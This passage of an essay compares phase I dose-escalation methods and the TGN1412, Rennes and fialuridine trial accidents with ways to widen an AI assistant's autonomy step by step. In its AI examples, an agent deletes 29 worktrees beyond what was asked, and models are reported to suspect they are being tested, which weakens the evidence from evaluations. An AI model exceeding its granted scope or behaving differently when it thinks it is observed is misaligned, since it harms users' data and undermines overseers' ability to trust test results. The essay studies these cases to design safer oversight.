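Loosening the bound can also break coherence, the requirement that a trial never raise the dose right after a toxicity. (The full definition also forbids lowering the dose right after a patient has no toxicity.) Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that escalation with overdose control is coherent if the bound stays fixed. A toxicity makes it more likely that the maximum tolerated dose is low, so no dose becomes less likely to be an overdose, and the highest dose within the bound can't go up. If the team raises the bound at the same time, that dose may go up despite the toxicity.

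Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, calculated how much the bound must rise for the dose to increase after a toxicity. In one simulated trial with a 25 per cent bound, patient 24 received 260 mg per square metre and had a toxicity. With the bound unchanged, the next patient would get 252. Raising the bound to 30 per cent would give that patient more than 260, and real trials have used steps of that size. After patient 2, the bound would have had to rise to 50 per cent, because one more toxicity changes the estimate much more early in a trial than later on.

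Such increases seem to be rare. In the simulations by Wheeler and colleagues, they followed fewer than one in 200 of the steps in the bound. When the trial could use any dose, they averaged only 3.5 mg per square metre. When it had six fixed dose levels, incoherent increases were much rarer, but each one was 50 mg.

Wheeler and colleagues fix this by raising the bound only after a patient has no toxicity, which guarantees coherence. In a 40-patient trial with a target of one third, a bound that starts at 25 per cent would rise by about two percentage points after each such patient. This version found the right dose about as well as the incoherent ones. Even so, the trial in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) raises its bound by five percentage points at every new dose, whatever happened to the last patient.

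The same precaution would suit an assistant that gains freedom as it gains experience. A schedule that widens the assistant's permissions every week could do so the day after a user objected to something. This can't happen if only accepted actions count towards wider permissions. But that rule depends on users noticing mistakes, because an unnoticed error would count as an accepted action.

### What the bound guarantees

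*GUIP1*, a paper on dose-finding software, states the guarantee as a limit on the expected proportion of patients who receive an overdose. That expectation is an average over many drugs whose tolerated doses are spread out as the prior assumes, so the guarantee doesn't cover any particular drug. If the highest tolerated dose in the five-level example is level 2, every patient given level 3 will receive an overdose until the results bring the dose down. In Bartroff and Lai's simulations, the share of patients overdosed more than doubled when the tolerated dose was near the bottom of the expected range.

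Individual trials can turn out badly even when the model is right. The 2024 design by Tighiouart and Rogatko starts with a bound of 10 per cent and raises it to 50. They simulated 20-patient trials using the type of curve the design assumes. When the tolerated dose was 4.53 mg per kilogram, in a range from 0.8 to 15, about 23 per cent of trials ended with toxicities in more than 43 per cent of patients, compared with a target of 33 per cent.

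A low bound may not even produce a low dose. In that design, if the first patient has no more than mild side effects at 0.8 mg, the calculated dose for the second is far above 1.6 mg. The second patient receives 1.6 mg only because a separate rule forbids more than doubling the dose. Under the prior, the highest tolerated dose is quite likely to be high, so a high dose can have a small calculated probability of being an overdose.

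The bound also does not reflect how severe a toxicity is. Trial teams allow for that when they choose the target rate. Tighiouart and Rogatko say this rate should be fairly high when the toxicity is reversible or not fatal, and low when it is life-threatening. Their later paper cites trials with targets of 10, 25 and 33 per cent. A 25 per cent bound on the probability of exceeding a 10 per cent toxicity rate is much stricter than the same bound on exceeding 33 per cent.

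If the model is wrong, the calculated probability may differ from the true one by any amount. The evidence on curves of the wrong shape is fairly reassuring. Wheeler and colleagues tried two such curves, and the fixed bound still overdosed the fewest patients, though in both cases the tolerated dose was well inside the range. Leaving out information about patients can do more harm. Tighiouart and Rogatko use a trial of ABR-217620, a lung cancer drug, to show that omitting an important predictor of toxicity gives many patients severe side effects and many others doses that are too low. A design that ignores a real difference in the doses two groups tolerate overdoses more people, while adjusting for a difference that doesn't exist does little harm.

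The same goes for users. A model might correctly calculate that 10 per cent of users would object to an action, when nearly all the objectors keep unfinished work in their folders. For a user with unfinished work, the risk of an objection is close to 100 per cent, and an assistant could have found this out by looking in the folder.

### Safe exploration

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called safe exploration, which means learning by trial without taking unsafe actions. Some work from around 2020 used drug doses as its example. The methods offer very different guarantees.

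Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, try to treat as many patients effectively as possible while keeping the average toxicity rate across the trial below a target. This protects individual patients only weakly, because the average is 30 per cent even if half of them get a dose with a 50 per cent toxicity rate and the other half get one with a 10 per cent rate. Their method also starts by giving each dose, including the highest, to one patient.

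After that it uses only doses it classes as admissible. Shen and colleagues describe these as doses that meet the limit with high confidence, but their formula applies the margin of error in the dose's favour, so a dose stays admissible until the results rule it out, much as in the interval designs. Shen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a fixed figure however large the trial grows. This guarantee is useful for a website with a million visitors but offers little reassurance in a trial of 30 people.

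Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) set a much stricter requirement in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*. They call a learner δ-safe if, with probability 1 − δ, every action it takes during the run is safe. In the simplest version, harm is proportional to the dose.

1. Start each drug at a dose already known to be safe, and measure its effects many times.
2. Estimate how fast harm rises with the dose, with a margin of error.
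3. Move to the highest dose that would be safe even if harm rises as fast as the margin allows.
4. Halve the margin and repeat, dropping drugs that can no longer turn out to be the best.

A limit on the risk of harm over a whole run is far stricter than the same limit on each step. If 24 patients each had an independent 25 per cent risk of an overdose, the chance that none of them received one would be about one in a thousand. An agent that takes 20 actions for one task, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of going too far, has a 33 per cent chance of doing so at least once. To keep the risk for the whole task below 2 per cent, it would have to limit the risk of each action to about 0.1 per cent.

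Such strictness takes a lot of data. With two drugs, a δ of 5 per cent and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1, the formula requires 1,020 measurements of each drug in the third round alone. No user would let an assistant make a thousand small deletions to collect that much data. The method also needs a safe starting point and harm that rises steadily with the dose. An assistant has a safe starting point, since it can nearly always do nothing or ask, but the harm from its actions often doesn't rise steadily.

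### When harm itself is uncertain

Unlike a trial team, which calculates the probability of an event it has already defined, an assistant has to average over different ideas of what the user would count as harm. It multiplies the probability that each idea is right by the probability that the action would be harmful under that idea, then adds up the results.

In the worktree example, "Yeah go ahead" left a 90 per cent chance that deleting everything would go too far, so almost any bound would have blocked it. The reply "yes, all of them" would have cut that chance to 23 per cent. With a bound of 25 per cent, the agent could then have force-deleted all 29 folders, despite the remaining risk that the user had meant something else.

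An average can also hide a serious possibility. Suppose an assistant is considering whether to clear out a project folder. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to the user seeing the contents as clutter, 30 per cent to only a few recent files mattering, and 10 per cent to the folder being the user's only record of the project. The chances of regret in these cases are 1, 5 and 90 per cent respectively. The average risk is about 11 per cent, well within a bound of 25 per cent. If the last case deserved 40 per cent and the other two shrank in proportion, the risk would be about 37 per cent, which is over the bound.

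Risk-averse planning, an older approach in AI, judges an action by the worst outcome the system considers plausible. If "plausible" means any idea with a probability of at least 5 per cent, the assistant assumes a 90 per cent chance of regret and leaves the folder alone. The decision then depends much less on the exact probabilities, but it depends heavily on the cut-off. If the cut-off were one in a thousand, the assistant could find, for almost any action, some idea under which that action is harmful, and it would never do anything.

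A sensible compromise is to use the average for actions the user can undo and the worst plausible case for those they can't. Neither helps if the system's hypotheses don't include the correct one. For example, an assistant that doesn't account for the possibility that the folder is the only record will calculate a risk of about 2 per cent.

### Is 25 per cent too much?

Ethics committees accept a 25 per cent bound on the probability of an overdose for cancer patients, but the same bound sounds reckless for an assistant. This is partly because an overdose only makes harm more likely, whereas an assistant that goes beyond what its user would accept has already done harm. If an overdose raises a patient's chance of a severe toxicity from 30 to 45 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of an overdose adds less than 4 percentage points to the patient's risk.

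The patients also have more to lose from caution, whereas a user whose assistant is too careful usually just has to answer a question.

The earlier comparison of acting with asking suggests setting the bound by dividing the loss from a question by the loss from a mistake. The bound is 25 per cent when a mistake loses four times as much as a question, which might be right for a badly named file or a message in the wrong folder. It is just under 2 per cent for the wrong guess that lost 10 points in the earlier example.

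The bound should be even lower for irreversible harm. Roughly 8,000 of the tool uses in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. If each had a 25 per cent chance of being something the user did not want, about 2,000 would be unwanted, compared with eight at 0.1 per cent.

But a bound of 0.1 per cent requires probabilities that are accurate to one in a thousand, and nothing in the record of dose-finding or language models suggests that anyone can estimate them that accurately. Underestimating the risk by 5 percentage points hardly matters when the bound is 25 per cent, but with a bound of 0.1 per cent it makes the true risk about 50 times what the developer intended. For deleting the only copy of something, always requiring confirmation is more dependable than setting a very low bound.

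A bound on each person's risk doesn't account for harm that falls on many people at once. Suppose a developer wants its assistant to start archiving old messages for a million users, and there is a 25 per cent chance that nearly all of them would object. Each user's risk is 25 per cent, the same as a patient's in a trial. But in a trial, the team lowers the dose for later patients after the first toxicities, so a wrong estimate injures only a few people before it is corrected. If the archiving starts for all the users on the same day, the developer can't correct the mistake before it affects everyone. To account for this, the developer would have to treat the million users as a single patient and weigh the total harm to them against the burden of asking a few hundred of them first.

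## Where to start and how fast to go up

A feasibility bound needs probabilities, and before anyone has taken a drug, these can come only from animal and laboratory tests. Two trials seriously harmed healthy volunteers after such tests had raised no concern. The London trial in 2006 started at too high a dose, and the Rennes trial in 2016 started low but raised the dose too far.

### Two ways to choose a first dose

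The older method starts from harm:

1. Give increasing doses to several animal species, and find the highest dose at which the animals show no harm.
2. Convert it to a human dose. For monkeys, this means dividing the dose per kilogram by about 3.2.
3. Divide the result by a safety factor, often 10.

The other method starts from effect. Researchers measure how strongly the drug acts on human cells, work out the smallest dose likely to do anything at all in a person, and start there or lower. If the drug works by attaching to a receptor (a molecule on the surface of a cell), they ask what share of the receptors it would occupy. In the simplest model, this share is

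C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors.

These methods can give very different first doses. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* compares them for an antibody against a brain tumour. Animal experiments suggested 0.6 mg per kilogram would be effective, so a safety factor of 10 would give a first dose of 0.06 mg per kilogram. The lowest-effect method gave a dose 1,040 times smaller, at which the antibody would occupy 0.17 per cent of its receptors. For antibodies that switch a receptor on, a safe first dose typically occupies well under 10 per cent.

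### Six volunteers in an hour

TGN1412 was an antibody that switches on T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had received 50 mg per kilogram every week for four weeks without apparent harm. By the three steps above, that result would have justified starting people at about 1.6 mg per kilogram. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg per kilogram, 16 times lower than that and 500 times lower than the monkeys' dose.

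On 13 March 2006, the contract research company Parexel began the trial in its unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Eight men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of them TGN1412 and two salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later took over their care, reports that five of the six men given the drug had a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion, and all six had lower back pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. By 16 hours after the infusions, doctors were moving all six into intensive care with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

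A government inquiry led by the medical scientist Gordon Duff calculated that the dose had occupied between 86 and 91 per cent of the target receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later measured about 45 to 80 per cent in the laboratory. Both estimates are far above 10 per cent. By the formula above, the concentration would have to be 81 times lower to reduce occupancy from 90 to 10 per cent, and about seven times lower to reduce it from 45 to 10 per cent.

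The later groups were due to receive 0.5, 2 and 5 mg per kilogram. If the first dose occupied 90 per cent of the receptors, the second would have occupied 98 per cent. The four doses covered a fiftyfold range, but the first already produced most of the binding.

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports the receptor's gene sequence in 25 monkeys. The outer part of the receptor, where the antibody attaches, is identical to ours, although some scientists had suspected a slight difference. The important difference seems to be which cells carry the receptor. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that the human cells that react most strongly are a type of experienced T cell, and monkeys' T cells lose the receptor as they develop into this type.

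Tests on human blood cells were misleading too. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* reports that T cells react to the antibody only after contact with other cells in the body's tissues, so T cells circulating in the blood don't respond. The same paper treats the later drug TAB08 as TGN1412 under a new name, while *In or out of control* describes it as a re-engineered version. Healthy volunteers received TAB08 at very low doses, and the results were good enough to lead to trials in arthritis patients. If TAB08 is the same antibody as TGN1412, the main mistake in 2006 was the dose.

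### One person first

Duff's inquiry made 22 recommendations (*Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*), including a broader approach to calculating the dose (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). The simplest was to give the first dose to only one person and leave enough time for any reaction to develop (Science|Business, *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*).

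The London trial had some sensible rules for raising the dose. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) shows that the protocol required at least 14 days of observation before each increase, and that the increases became smaller, from five times the previous dose to four times, then two and a half. But people in the same group were dosed only ten minutes apart.

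If the doses had been two hours apart, the first man would have been in pain before the second received the drug. His headache and sore back might not have stopped the trial, but with a five-hour gap the staff would also have seen his blood pressure falling. Blood tests could not have helped in time because the samples went to an outside laboratory.

The Royal Statistical Society recommends a "proper interval" between one person or group and the next, long enough for problems to appear, and wants each protocol to justify the interval's length. One design it suggests treats people in pairs, one on the drug and the other on a placebo. Treating 12 people this way takes five intervals. Treating them one at a time takes 11, but makes it harder for them to guess which they received. The Society found no compelling reason to treat everyone at once except speed, cost, convenience and more uniform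 measurements.

A single severe reaction can be convincing evidence that a drug is harmful. All six people given TGN1412 fell ill and the two given a placebo did not. That split alone is fairly weak evidence, since six illnesses among eight people would fall that way by chance one time in 28. But nobody doubted that the drug was responsible, because such reactions almost never follow a placebo and these began so soon after the infusions. One man's reaction would have been nearly as persuasive as six. However, treating one person first reliably reveals only harm that affects almost everyone. If a drug injures one person in ten, the first person will be unharmed nine times out of ten.

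### From 20 mg to 50 mg

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. The Portuguese company Bial was developing the drug, apparently for nerve pain, and the research company Biotrial ran the trial in Rennes. After the accident, the French medicines agency (ANSM) set up an independent committee, whose findings are in the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016).

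The first dose was 0.25 mg, about 1/400 of the human equivalent of the highest dose that was harmless in animals. Single doses then went up to 100 mg without serious harm. Other groups took the drug every day for ten days, with the daily dose rising from 2.5 mg in the first group to 5, 10 and 20 mg in the next three. The fifth group began taking 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016.

On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six volunteers on the drug went to hospital and later died. The other five received their sixth dose the next morning. Four of them developed neurological symptoms, and two still had problems when they left hospital. None of the 84 other people who had taken the drug suffered serious harm.

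The volunteers' results had already undermined the plan. Animal studies had suggested that 10 to 40 mg would block the enzyme completely. In people, the first dose of 0.25 mg blocked about half of the enzyme's activity, and 5 mg blocked nearly all of it. The first dose was therefore well above the lowest dose with any effect, even though it was 40 times below the bottom of the predicted range. The lowest-effect method can fail in the same way, because it also depends on a prediction.

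Above 5 mg, raising the dose could hardly block the enzyme any further, but it could make the drug act on other parts of the brain. BIA 10-2474 was not very selective. It blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block its target, while a similar Pfizer drug did so at about 14,000 times. US and European regulators later concluded that the injuries came from an off-target effect specific to this drug, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

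Each earlier increase had doubled the daily dose, but the last, from 20 mg to 50 mg, multiplied it by two and a half. ANSM's committee thought that common sense called for smaller increases near the top. When the team gave 50 mg, its latest measurements of the drug in volunteers' blood came from the 10 mg group. Those results could not show that, from 20 mg upwards, the amount in the blood was rising faster than the dose. Nineteen days had passed since the end of the 20 mg group, but the pause was of limited use without that group's blood results.

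Animal studies gave at most an ambiguous warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* points to deaths among the test animals, and to weakness and poor coordination even below toxic doses. The French committee knew of deaths at very high doses but found no signal that should have ruled out a human trial. The committee cautions that someone looking back after an accident will probably find a result that seems to fit when animals have received such large doses.

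### An accident within the rules

The committee found that the protocol complied with the recommendations then in force. Two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), agreed in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* that it broke no rule but concluded that it did not protect volunteers well enough. For example, the protocol called for an end to dose increases if at least half of a group had severe reactions, but it did not say when to stop dosing within a group.

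The inspectors were more critical of what happened after the first volunteer went to hospital. More than ten hours after the admission, Biotrial gave the others their next dose without finding out how that person was. It did not tell them about the volunteer's condition or ask whether they still agreed to take part. The authorities heard about the accident only on 14 January. According to ANSM's committee, Biotrial did not at first think the drug could be responsible, but the inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel, say it had acknowledged a possible link. The inspectors' version probably deserves more weight because they, unlike the committee, were responsible for investigating the conduct of the trial.

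| Rule | London, 2006 | Rennes, 2016 (daily doses) |
|---|---|---|
| Start where the drug barely acts | No | No, as the volunteers' results later showed |
| Skip no planned level | Stopped at the first level | Followed |
| Make increases smaller near the top | Planned | No, the last one was larger |
| Treat one person first | No | No, only in the single-dose part |
| Pause between groups | 14 days planned | 19 days, without the latest blood results |

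How well a rule against skipping levels works depends on how the levels are spaced. The rule had no effect in Rennes because the large increase was part of the plan. It would have helped in the Neuenschwander trial, where the researchers skipped two levels going from 10 to 25 mg.

Smaller increases might not have prevented the Rennes accident. The traditional increase of 33 per cent would have taken the fifth group from 20 mg to about 27 mg a day. Over ten days that adds up to about 270 mg, slightly more than the 250 mg the first volunteer had taken before going to hospital. The committee suspected that the drug was building up in the brain, so 27 mg a day might also have caused harm, though perhaps more slowly.

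Lowering the maximum dose would have been more dependable. Once 5 mg had blocked nearly all the enzyme, there was little reason to keep a maximum of 100 mg. The committee recommends adjusting planned doses to a drug's measured effect in people as well as its level in their blood, and allowing for the most extreme volunteers as well as the average.

### A first exposure level

Testing an AI system before release is roughly like testing a drug on animals. Suppose an assistant loses no important files in a thousand simulated clean-ups. A developer could apply a safety factor and let it clean up a tenth as much for real users. This fails if real users' folders differ from the simulated ones in some way nobody has noticed, as the monkeys' T cells differed from people's.

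Another weakness of AI tests is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Some models have generated text during a test expressing suspicion that they were being tested. This doesn't prove that they behaved better because of it, but a clean result in such a test is weaker evidence of what a model will do in somebody's real mailbox.

Starting from effect makes a developer less dependent on these tests. The first exposure level is then the smallest useful action, such as archiving one message that the user can restore. A rough counterpart to receptor occupancy is the share of a user's files or messages that an action can reach. Gaubert's agent removed one worktree on request and then 29 more, which was nearly everything there. If it had doubled the number each time, it would have removed one, two, four, eight and then fifteen, and Gaubert could have checked the result after each batch.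 He would probably have objected after losing two extra worktrees instead of 29. The share doesn't measure the value of each worktree, though, so the agent would still have had to check for unfinished work.

### What a hundred clean deployments show

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four permission tiers for agents that help release software. In the first tier, the agent only makes recommendations. In the second, a person must approve each action. In the third, the agent acts alone within narrow limits, such as withdrawing a faulty version that reaches at most 20 per cent of traffic. In the fourth, it can act fully on its own, with continuous auditing and a switch to stop it.

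An agent moves from the third tier to the fourth after 100 deployments with a success rate of 95 per cent and no policy violations. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of 100 deployments without a violation is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent, so an agent with no recorded violations could still plausibly have a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 1 per cent would complete 100 deployments without a violation 37 per cent of the time.

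| Deployments without a violation | Highest violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 3 per cent may be acceptable for mistakes that engineers can reverse within minutes, but it is far too high for irreversible ones, since an agent that then made 1,000 deployments could commit 30 violations. The evidence for the first promotion is weaker still. That promotion requires 85 per cent accuracy over 30 decisions, but 26 correct decisions out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy of only 72 per cent.

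These figures also assume that someone notices every violation. If people notice only one in five, 100 apparently clean deployments are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 15 per cent. An action that no policy forbids doesn't count as a violation, even if the user hates it.

A longer record would not solve every problem, because the agent earns it under narrow limits and then works under much wider ones. Volunteers in Rennes took 20 mg a day for ten days without serious harm, but this turned out to be weak evidence about the safety of 50 mg. Baqar and colleagues tried their scheme for eight weeks on one web service, and their results are partly simulated. The agent did not get past the third tier, so the trial did not test the step to full autonomy.

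### More users or more power

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, a practice called a canary release. In the pipeline that Baqar and colleagues describe, a monitoring agent compares error rates and response times with fixed limits, then widens the release, pauses it, reduces its traffic or withdraws it.

The arithmetic behind the table also shows how fast such a release can grow. If n users have had the new version and none has come to serious harm, a rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible. When the next group is k times as large, the expected number of people harmed in it could be as high as

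(3 / n) × (k × n) = 3k

The limit depends only on how many times larger the next group is. Tenfold growth could harm up to about 30 people in the next group, and doubling could harm up to about six. Going from 100 users to a million takes four stages at tenfold growth and 14 at doubling. With a week's pause after each stage, tenfold growth would take about one month and doubling about three.

This works because each new user faces the same actions as the earlier ones. The calculation doesn't apply when the assistant starts taking a new kind of action, such as deleting messages instead of archiving them, because the earlier users provide almost no evidence about deletion. The increases can stay proportional when only the number of users grows, but they should become smaller as the actions become more serious. Changing one thing at a time is also safer. When the Rennes trial switched from single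 to daily doses, it went back to 2.5 mg, although people had already taken far larger single doses. An assistant that archives mail for a million people should likewise start deleting it for very few of them.

Each pause has to be long enough for harm to appear and for someone to report it. Ten minutes was too short in London, and in Rennes the blood results were still missing after 19 days. Crashes show up in error rates within minutes, but a user may not notice for weeks that a message was deleted. No reasonable pause is long enough to catch harm that takes months to appear.

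The developer also needs a rule for stopping in the middle of a stage, which the Rennes protocol lacked. While a new power has only a few hundred users, the developer should suspend it for everyone after a single report of permanent loss, until someone has found the cause. With a million users, false reports would arrive every day, so the developer would need a quick way to check reports before suspending the power.

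## Harm that shows up late

Every phase I protocol sets an observation window, the period in which a patient's side effects count towards the next dosing decision. In cancer trials this is usually the first cycle of treatment. But many newer cancer drugs, including immunotherapies, can cause toxicity weeks or months after treatment starts, according to *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026). A longer window captures more of this harm, though new patients keep arriving while the team waits.

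### Eighteen patients before the first result

Thall gives the example of a trial with a three-month window and six new patients a month. If the trial treats everyone on arrival, about 18 people will have received the drug before the first patient's outcome is complete. Many phase I trials have only 20 to 40 patients, so between 45 and 90 per cent of them could get a dose chosen without any complete results. Thall calls an adaptive rule "virtually useless" in this situation.

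The difficulty depends on the length of the window divided by the average time between arrivals. *BE-BOIN*, a paper on a design for late toxicity, finds that this ratio affects a design's performance more than the window alone does. The ratio is 18 in Thall's example. It is four with a 28-day window and one patient a week. In that case, *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* points out, three earlier outcomes could still be pending when the fifth patient arrives. *TrialDesignBench* (2026), a test of language models on trial design, calls for a design that can use incomplete results when the ratio is four or more and the protocol doesn't say whether to wait.

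### The fialuridine trial

In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested fialuridine in people with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. The drug resembles a building block of DNA, and doctors hoped it would stop the virus from copying itself. The fullest account is the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US health department commissioned from outside experts.

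The trial had 15 patients and was due to last six months. Eleven of them had already taken fialuridine for four weeks in an earlier trial, with mild side effects. The staff knew these patients well, so ten of them started between 23 March and 21 April without the usual delay to watch for toxicity. The trial's other five patients started in June.

For eight weeks the side effects were mild and the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell steeply. Then the nausea, cramps and diarrhoea got worse. When the investigators met on 22 June, three of the first ten patients were no longer taking the drug, but the virus had become undetectable in six of the ten. The investigators decided to continue for another week. Three days later, a man who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went to hospital with a failing liver.

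The investigators ended the trial the next day, but seven of the first ten patients developed severe toxicity. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants. One man had no new complaints on the day the trial ended, and his liver was still working well, but he died 20 days later.

Starting patients further apart would probably have saved lives. All seven patients whose livers failed had taken the drug for at least nine weeks, and the first failure came after about 13. If patients had started two weeks apart and the first had fallen ill on the same timetable, only three patients, instead of ten, would have started at least nine weeks before the trial ended.

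### Warnings with other explanations

There had been signs of trouble before and during the trial, and each had another plausible cause.

| Sign | Explanation at the time | Later view of the Institute of Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve damage in a man five months after his last dose | He had had similar symptoms five years before | Almost certainly caused by fialuridine |
| A man's death from liver failure four months after treatment | He had since had gallbladder surgery and other treatment | The first clear case of fialuridine poisoning |
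| Sharp rises in liver enzymes in the blood | The body was clearing the virus | Probably correct |
| Deaths after a second course of the drug in patients with HIV | Existing illness or other drugs | Still the likelier causes |
| Raised liver enzymes in two healthy volunteers | None offered, but the doses were tiny and neither had symptoms | Not a reason to stop other trials |

The investigators responded to the nerve damage by adding nerve tests to the next trial. They chose not to set a rule for reducing the dose when liver enzymes rose, because it could have ended treatment for patients who were getting better. Such a rule would have given poor warning of harm anyway, since the Institute of Medicine found unremarkable enzyme changes in the patients who died.

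Three official reviews disagreed about how to interpret these events. A task force of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reanalysed three earlier trials of fialuridine and a closely related drug. It counted every large rise in liver enzymes as possible drug damage and found such rises in 24 of 79 patients. It also found ten illnesses or deaths that might have involved the liver or pancreas. The investigators had judged each case separately, without estimating beforehand how many deaths to expect, and had blamed none of the ten on the drug. The task force wanted companies to start by assuming that the drug had caused every such event, then argue against that assumption.

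The Los Angeles Times (1995) summarised the task force's report as faulting the researchers for misplaced optimism, although the task force had not set out to decide whether anyone could have predicted the deaths. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reports that an NIH panel concluded the deaths seemed to be "an unavoidable accident". The Institute of Medicine largely agreed with the panel and found no negligence. It objected that most approved drugs for serious diseases would look dangerous if every later illness counted against them. The campaign group Public Citizen (1993) went much further than the FDA and accused Eli Lilly, the drug's licensee, of covering up evidence of liver damage.

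On numbers alone, the single death in the previous trial could easily have been a coincidence. The Institute of Medicine assumed that 2 to 4 per cent of hepatitis B patients like these die each year, which implies a 21 to 38 per cent chance of at least one death among 24 patients in six months. But the man who died had a very odd combination of normal liver enzymes, a dangerous build-up of acid in his blood and, at autopsy, fat throughout his liver cells. The investigators remembered the case and stopped the new trial within 12 hours of recognising the same pattern.

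The NIH panel and the Institute of Medicine are probably right that nobody could have proved the cause by March 1993, but that doesn't justify starting ten people within a month. An unexplained death can be a good reason to go slowly even when it isn't a strong enough reason to stop. The Institute of Medicine itself recommends that future trials consider whether there is enough evidence of safety to enrol a large group at once.

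Longer follow-up would not have settled the matter. The FDA wanted to monitor patients for six to nine months after early trials, but the NIH panel rejected this as too costly, according to The Pharma Letter's *Federal scientists cleared by NIH*. The previous trial had already followed its patients for six months, so the investigators knew about the nerve damage and the death, but they had difficulty working out the cause so long after treatment.

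### Choosing doses before the results are in

The safest way to handle delayed harm is to wait for each patient's full result before treating the next, but this can take years. Tighiouart, Liu and Rogatko (2014), in *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity*, simulated trials of 48 patients and measured the trials' length in observation windows.

| Patients arriving per window | Median length if each patient waits for all earlier results | Median length with partial weights |
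|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 windows | 48 windows |
| 2 | 65 windows | 25 windows |
| 4 | 62 windows | 14 windows |

If the window is four weeks and four patients arrive in each window, a trial that waits takes nearly five years, compared with about one year for a trial that uses partial weights. Treating patients in groups would shorten the wait.

Partial weighting partly counts patients who are still under observation. A patient who has gone a quarter of the observation window without a toxicity has a weight, w, of 0.25. If p is the toxicity rate at that patient's dose, the calculation uses 1 − w × p as the probability of the result so far, instead of the 1 − p it uses for a patient who finishes the window without a toxicity. A patient who has a toxicity counts in full immediately.

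In the earlier worked example, the target is 25 per cent, and if three patients complete the window at level 3 without a toxicity, the next group gets level 4. Suppose the window is four weeks and the next patient arrives after one week. The estimated toxicity risks are then 21 per cent for level 3 and 33 per cent for level 4, so the patient gets level 3. If the patient arrives after two weeks instead, the estimates are 18 and 30 per cent, and the patient gets level 4.

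This adds no delay, but it assumes that toxicities are spread evenly over the window. If they all came in the fourth week, the first two weeks would provide no evidence of safety, yet the dose would still go up. *Practical modifications to the time to event continual reassessment method* finds that partial weighting raises doses too aggressively when patients arrive quickly and toxicity comes late. The 2026 paper on adaptive weighting estimates the timing of toxicities from the trial's own data, which should help later in a trial, but only after some late toxicities have occurred.

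A trial can also pause enrolment when too many results are pending. The same paper on practical modifications reports that a suspension rule made partial weighting much safer. Song and Ivanova propose a rule that limits how many patients may have enrolled at each point in a trial. The time lost depends on the limit. In Thall's example, allowing only three patients with pending results at a time would stretch the enrolment of 30 people from about five months to at least 27 months.

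The third remedy, looking ahead, loses no accuracy. Before treating a new patient, the team works out which dose it would choose under every possible combination of pending results. If the dose is always the same, the team does not need to wait. In the worked example, the cautious version of the continual reassessment method goes down to level 1 after either two or three toxicities in a group of three. If the first two patients have both had toxicities, the next group can therefore start at level 1 without waiting for the third patient's result. If the dose depends on the pending results, the team has to wait, which is more likely when many results are pending.

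In *Accrual Strategies for Phase I Trials with Delayed Patient Outcome*, Thall, Lee and colleagues (1999) compared waiting, using this shortcut, with treating everyone on arrival. They simulated leukaemia trials of 30 patients with a five-week window, so at three arrivals a week, half of the patients arrive within the first window. When the highest of seven doses was the right one, treating on arrival found it in 33 per cent of trials, compared with 69 per cent for waiting after each patient. When the trial started at the right dose, the two approaches did about equally well.

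Waiting also harmed patients by keeping some out of the trial. Thall and colleagues assumed that one patient in five could not wait, since this leukaemia kills within months if treatment fails. If these patients arrived while the trial was closed, they got standard therapy instead. The trial turned away far fewer people when it treated patients in pairs rather than one at a time.

### More updates than results

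Developers face the same problem when they keep changing an AI system in response to recent feedback. Here the ratio is the time harm takes to appear divided by the time between updates. If harm takes a month to appear and developers update the system daily, they will make about 30 updates based only on early signals.

Some systems change even faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that learns from users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor, the company that makes the model, says most other providers release a new model only every few months. Users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour, so if they spot a mistake at once, their feedback arrives before the next update. But if a fault in the code takes 30 days to surface, the model could go through 144 updates first.

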